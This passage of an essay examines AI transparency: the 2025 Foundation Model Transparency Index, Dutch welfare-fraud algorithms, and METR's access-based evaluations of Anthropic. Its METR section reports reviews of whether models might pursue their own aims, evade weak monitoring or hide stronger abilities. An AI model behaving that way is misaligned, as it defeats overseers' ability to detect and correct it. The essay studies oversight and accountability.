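An annual transparency score is the nearest thing to a register of compliance for companies that build large models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and what happens after release. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use the models and with what effects.

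The fall in the average somewhat overstates the change, because in 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and graded several companies, including xAI, for the first time. The new companies don't explain why Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* singles out, though tougher indicators might explain part of it. Between 2023 and 2024, all eight developers graded in both editions had improved their scores, by 19 points on average, and it looked as though a public ranking might be enough to shame companies into disclosing more.

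In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine on the "upstream" questions, which concern what goes into a model. One explanation is that a bank buying a model can insist on documentation in a way that a person using a free chatbot can't. But the group is small, and IBM's near-perfect score must account for a good part of its average. Stanford HAI thinks disclosure depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

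The index also measures whether a company has published something, not whether it is true or whether anyone has acted on it. A company could score well by honestly describing a model whose internal workings nobody understands. Advocates of use disclosure can fairly answer that the gaps the index records are basic. A company can say where its training data came from without any advance in interpretability.

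### Three Dutch welfare systems

In the Netherlands, courts and reporters have examined systems that look for benefit fraud, as the council's does. The first was System Risk Indication, or SyRI, which let public authorities combine records, including those on tax, work, benefits and housing, and flag people as worth investigating. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled in *NJCM v. the Netherlands* that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life.

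The state had refused to disclose SyRI's risk model or the indicators it used, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore couldn't verify the state's description of how the system worked, or its assurance that there were safeguards against discrimination. They also noted that the law didn't require anyone to tell people that the system had flagged them. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But an interference with private life needs a justification that someone can check, and the state had withheld the information needed to check it.

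The claimants won without anyone having seen the model. They succeeded because the court could treat secrecy as a failure to justify the model's use, not because of notice or knowledge of the model's internals. The state did not appeal. The ruling supports the case for public justification more than the case for any kind of technical disclosure. However, it depends on human rights law that binds governments, so a company that kept its model secret would not automatically lose.

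Reporters obtained much more information about a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank around 30,000 welfare recipients a year for investigation. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, describes obtaining the code and the finished model through freedom of information requests. The city also released the training data, apparently by accident. The data covered 12,707 people the city had previously investigated, with their names removed.

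The reporters ran the model on their own computers. They invented typical welfare recipients, changed one characteristic at a time and recorded how the score changed. Scores rose for women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch. The model's 315 inputs included caseworkers' subjective judgements, such as how someone presented themselves. Each test resembles the counterfactual sentence in the claimant's letter, but the reporters used many tests to expose a pattern, which a letter about one claim can't do.

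They tested the model from the outside, even though they had all of its internals. It consisted of 500 decision trees, and reading them one by one would reveal little about how the city treated single mothers. Documents alone wouldn't have been enough either. Readers could have learned from a list of inputs that the model used language skills, but only running it could show in which direction those skills changed the results and by how much.

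The training data covered only people whom Rotterdam had chosen to investigate, so the reporters couldn't use it to determine how much fraud there was among everyone else. The city's audit office had warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city suspended it that year, well before the reporters published. Their investigation added public evidence that people in other cities could use.

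Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes when it developed Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, draws on unusually open access to the city's documents, code and test results. The city listed the system in its algorithm register, consulted experts and hired outside advisers to look for bias. It used only 15 inputs, leaving out nationality, gender and age, and chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score, much as the formula for *z* does.

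The city's tests nevertheless showed that the first version wrongly flagged too many people of non-Dutch nationality. The developers adjusted the weight of different groups in the training data, which reduced the disparity. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Amsterdam abandoned the model in November 2023.

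The Smart Check case suggests that a readable model doesn't necessarily protect people. Everyone involved could see how Smart Check calculated its scores, but only a comparison of outcomes for real people showed that the model had failed. The register entry didn't reveal the failure either. An advisory council that represented welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on and questioned whether the city should build such a system at all. Its members didn't need the test results to ask that, and Pamuk would presumably say it was the right question.

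Defenders of mechanistic interpretability can reasonably reply that both city cases involved small models and that the harm was visible in the models' scores. Seth and Sankarapu's argument about concealment concerns large general-purpose models, which a reporter can't test simply by changing one input and watching the result.

### An evaluator inside the company

Reporters can't obtain frontier models, the most capable AI models, through freedom of information requests, so the public depends on evaluators that the companies give access to. The best-documented arrangement is between Anthropic and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that tests frontier models.

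Early on, METR could reassure readers about the information withheld from them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR full and redacted drafts of its report, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers could therefore assess the argument from the public version.

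METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, it wrote about the company's February report on automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it poor evidence about the overall risk.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. They worked only from the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to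 cause one. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. But a reader of that version couldn't have known about the monitoring examples. The useful information was in a document that only the evaluators could read. They used it to correct the impression the public version gave, though they couldn't share everything that had changed their minds.

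### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence removed

METR went much deeper in its November assessment, which examined how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its development of new AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

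METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence for this is based on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
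| The same index, with other choices about the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and called that guess substantially uncertain.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

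Even so, the access revealed information that no outsider could have found. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was a defensible description of 1.97, but "roughly 2" would have told the public much more.

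The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for acceleration of this kind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones, so METR's work may not have been the reason.

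METR did this work by studying a company's records and questioning its staff, as a good auditor of the council would, without tracing the computation inside a model. People who put internal workings first can point to the October review, in which evaluators doubted that their methods would detect a greater danger, and can argue that mechanistic evidence should fill that gap. So far, though, outsiders have obtained their main findings about frontier companies from documents, data and interviews.

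### Trusting a verdict without its grounds

Someone who can't see an expert's evidence can still learn from the verdict. How much she should learn depends on how often the expert would have reached the same verdict if it were false. Suppose she thinks there is a chance *p* that a model is safe. An evaluator approves safe models with probability *a* and unsafe ones with probability *b*. After hearing that the evaluator has approved this model, she should think it safe with probability:

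> p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If she starts at 50%, and the evaluator approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, the approval should raise her estimate to 82%. If a more lenient evaluator approves 95% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones, her estimate should rise only to 58%. These figures are invented, and the public can't observe the real ones, but there are clues to whether *b* is high.

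An evaluator's record of giving unwelcome verdicts is one clue, and METR has given several. Another is whether its methods could detect a problem. An honest evaluator with weak methods will approve many unsafe models, and the October reviewers said they weren't confident of detecting a higher risk. Their judgement that the risk was low should therefore reassure outsiders only a little, even those who trust them. A company's right to veto publication also raises *b*, because the public might never see a damning review. Anthropic didn't use its veto in October, but other reviews may have been blocked without the public hearing of them.

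The November finding differs because part of its evidence is public. Outsiders can check that the benchmark scores point to some acceleration, and that different analysis choices would put it anywhere from slight to nearly threefold. They have to rely on METR for its narrower conclusion and for its view of what that conclusion means for risk. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development happening "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. I think a careful reader can accept that Anthropic's progress has probably sped up and that people with good access take this seriously, but has much less reason to treat the twofold figure as established.

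Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if the rules that bind accountants applied to it.

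The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer because, in Bovens's terms, METR can question Anthropic and pass judgement but must rely on others to impose consequences. METR's defenders can cite what it published in May and November as evidence of its independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for METR, says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. It also says Anthropic prefers this arrangement to publishing everything because some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Those are fair reasons for some secrecy, but the arrangement gives Anthropic the final say over how much the public can check.

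Several weeks before the November assessment, Cotra, who works at METR, argued for more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that investigators should focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in moving fast could join the argument. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones unnoticed. She accepts that there will be redactions, but wants outsiders to have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, not that their scientific judgement is sound. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, although METR was open about where and why.

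Legislators could be given access to material withheld from the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation and accepts that the redactions were necessary to get a report at all, but backs a call for the US Congress to subpoena the company. In Britain, the House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in late November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

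The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but not for withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, voters still won't see the evidence, but they will have representatives who have seen it, who don't work in the AI industry, and whom they can vote out.
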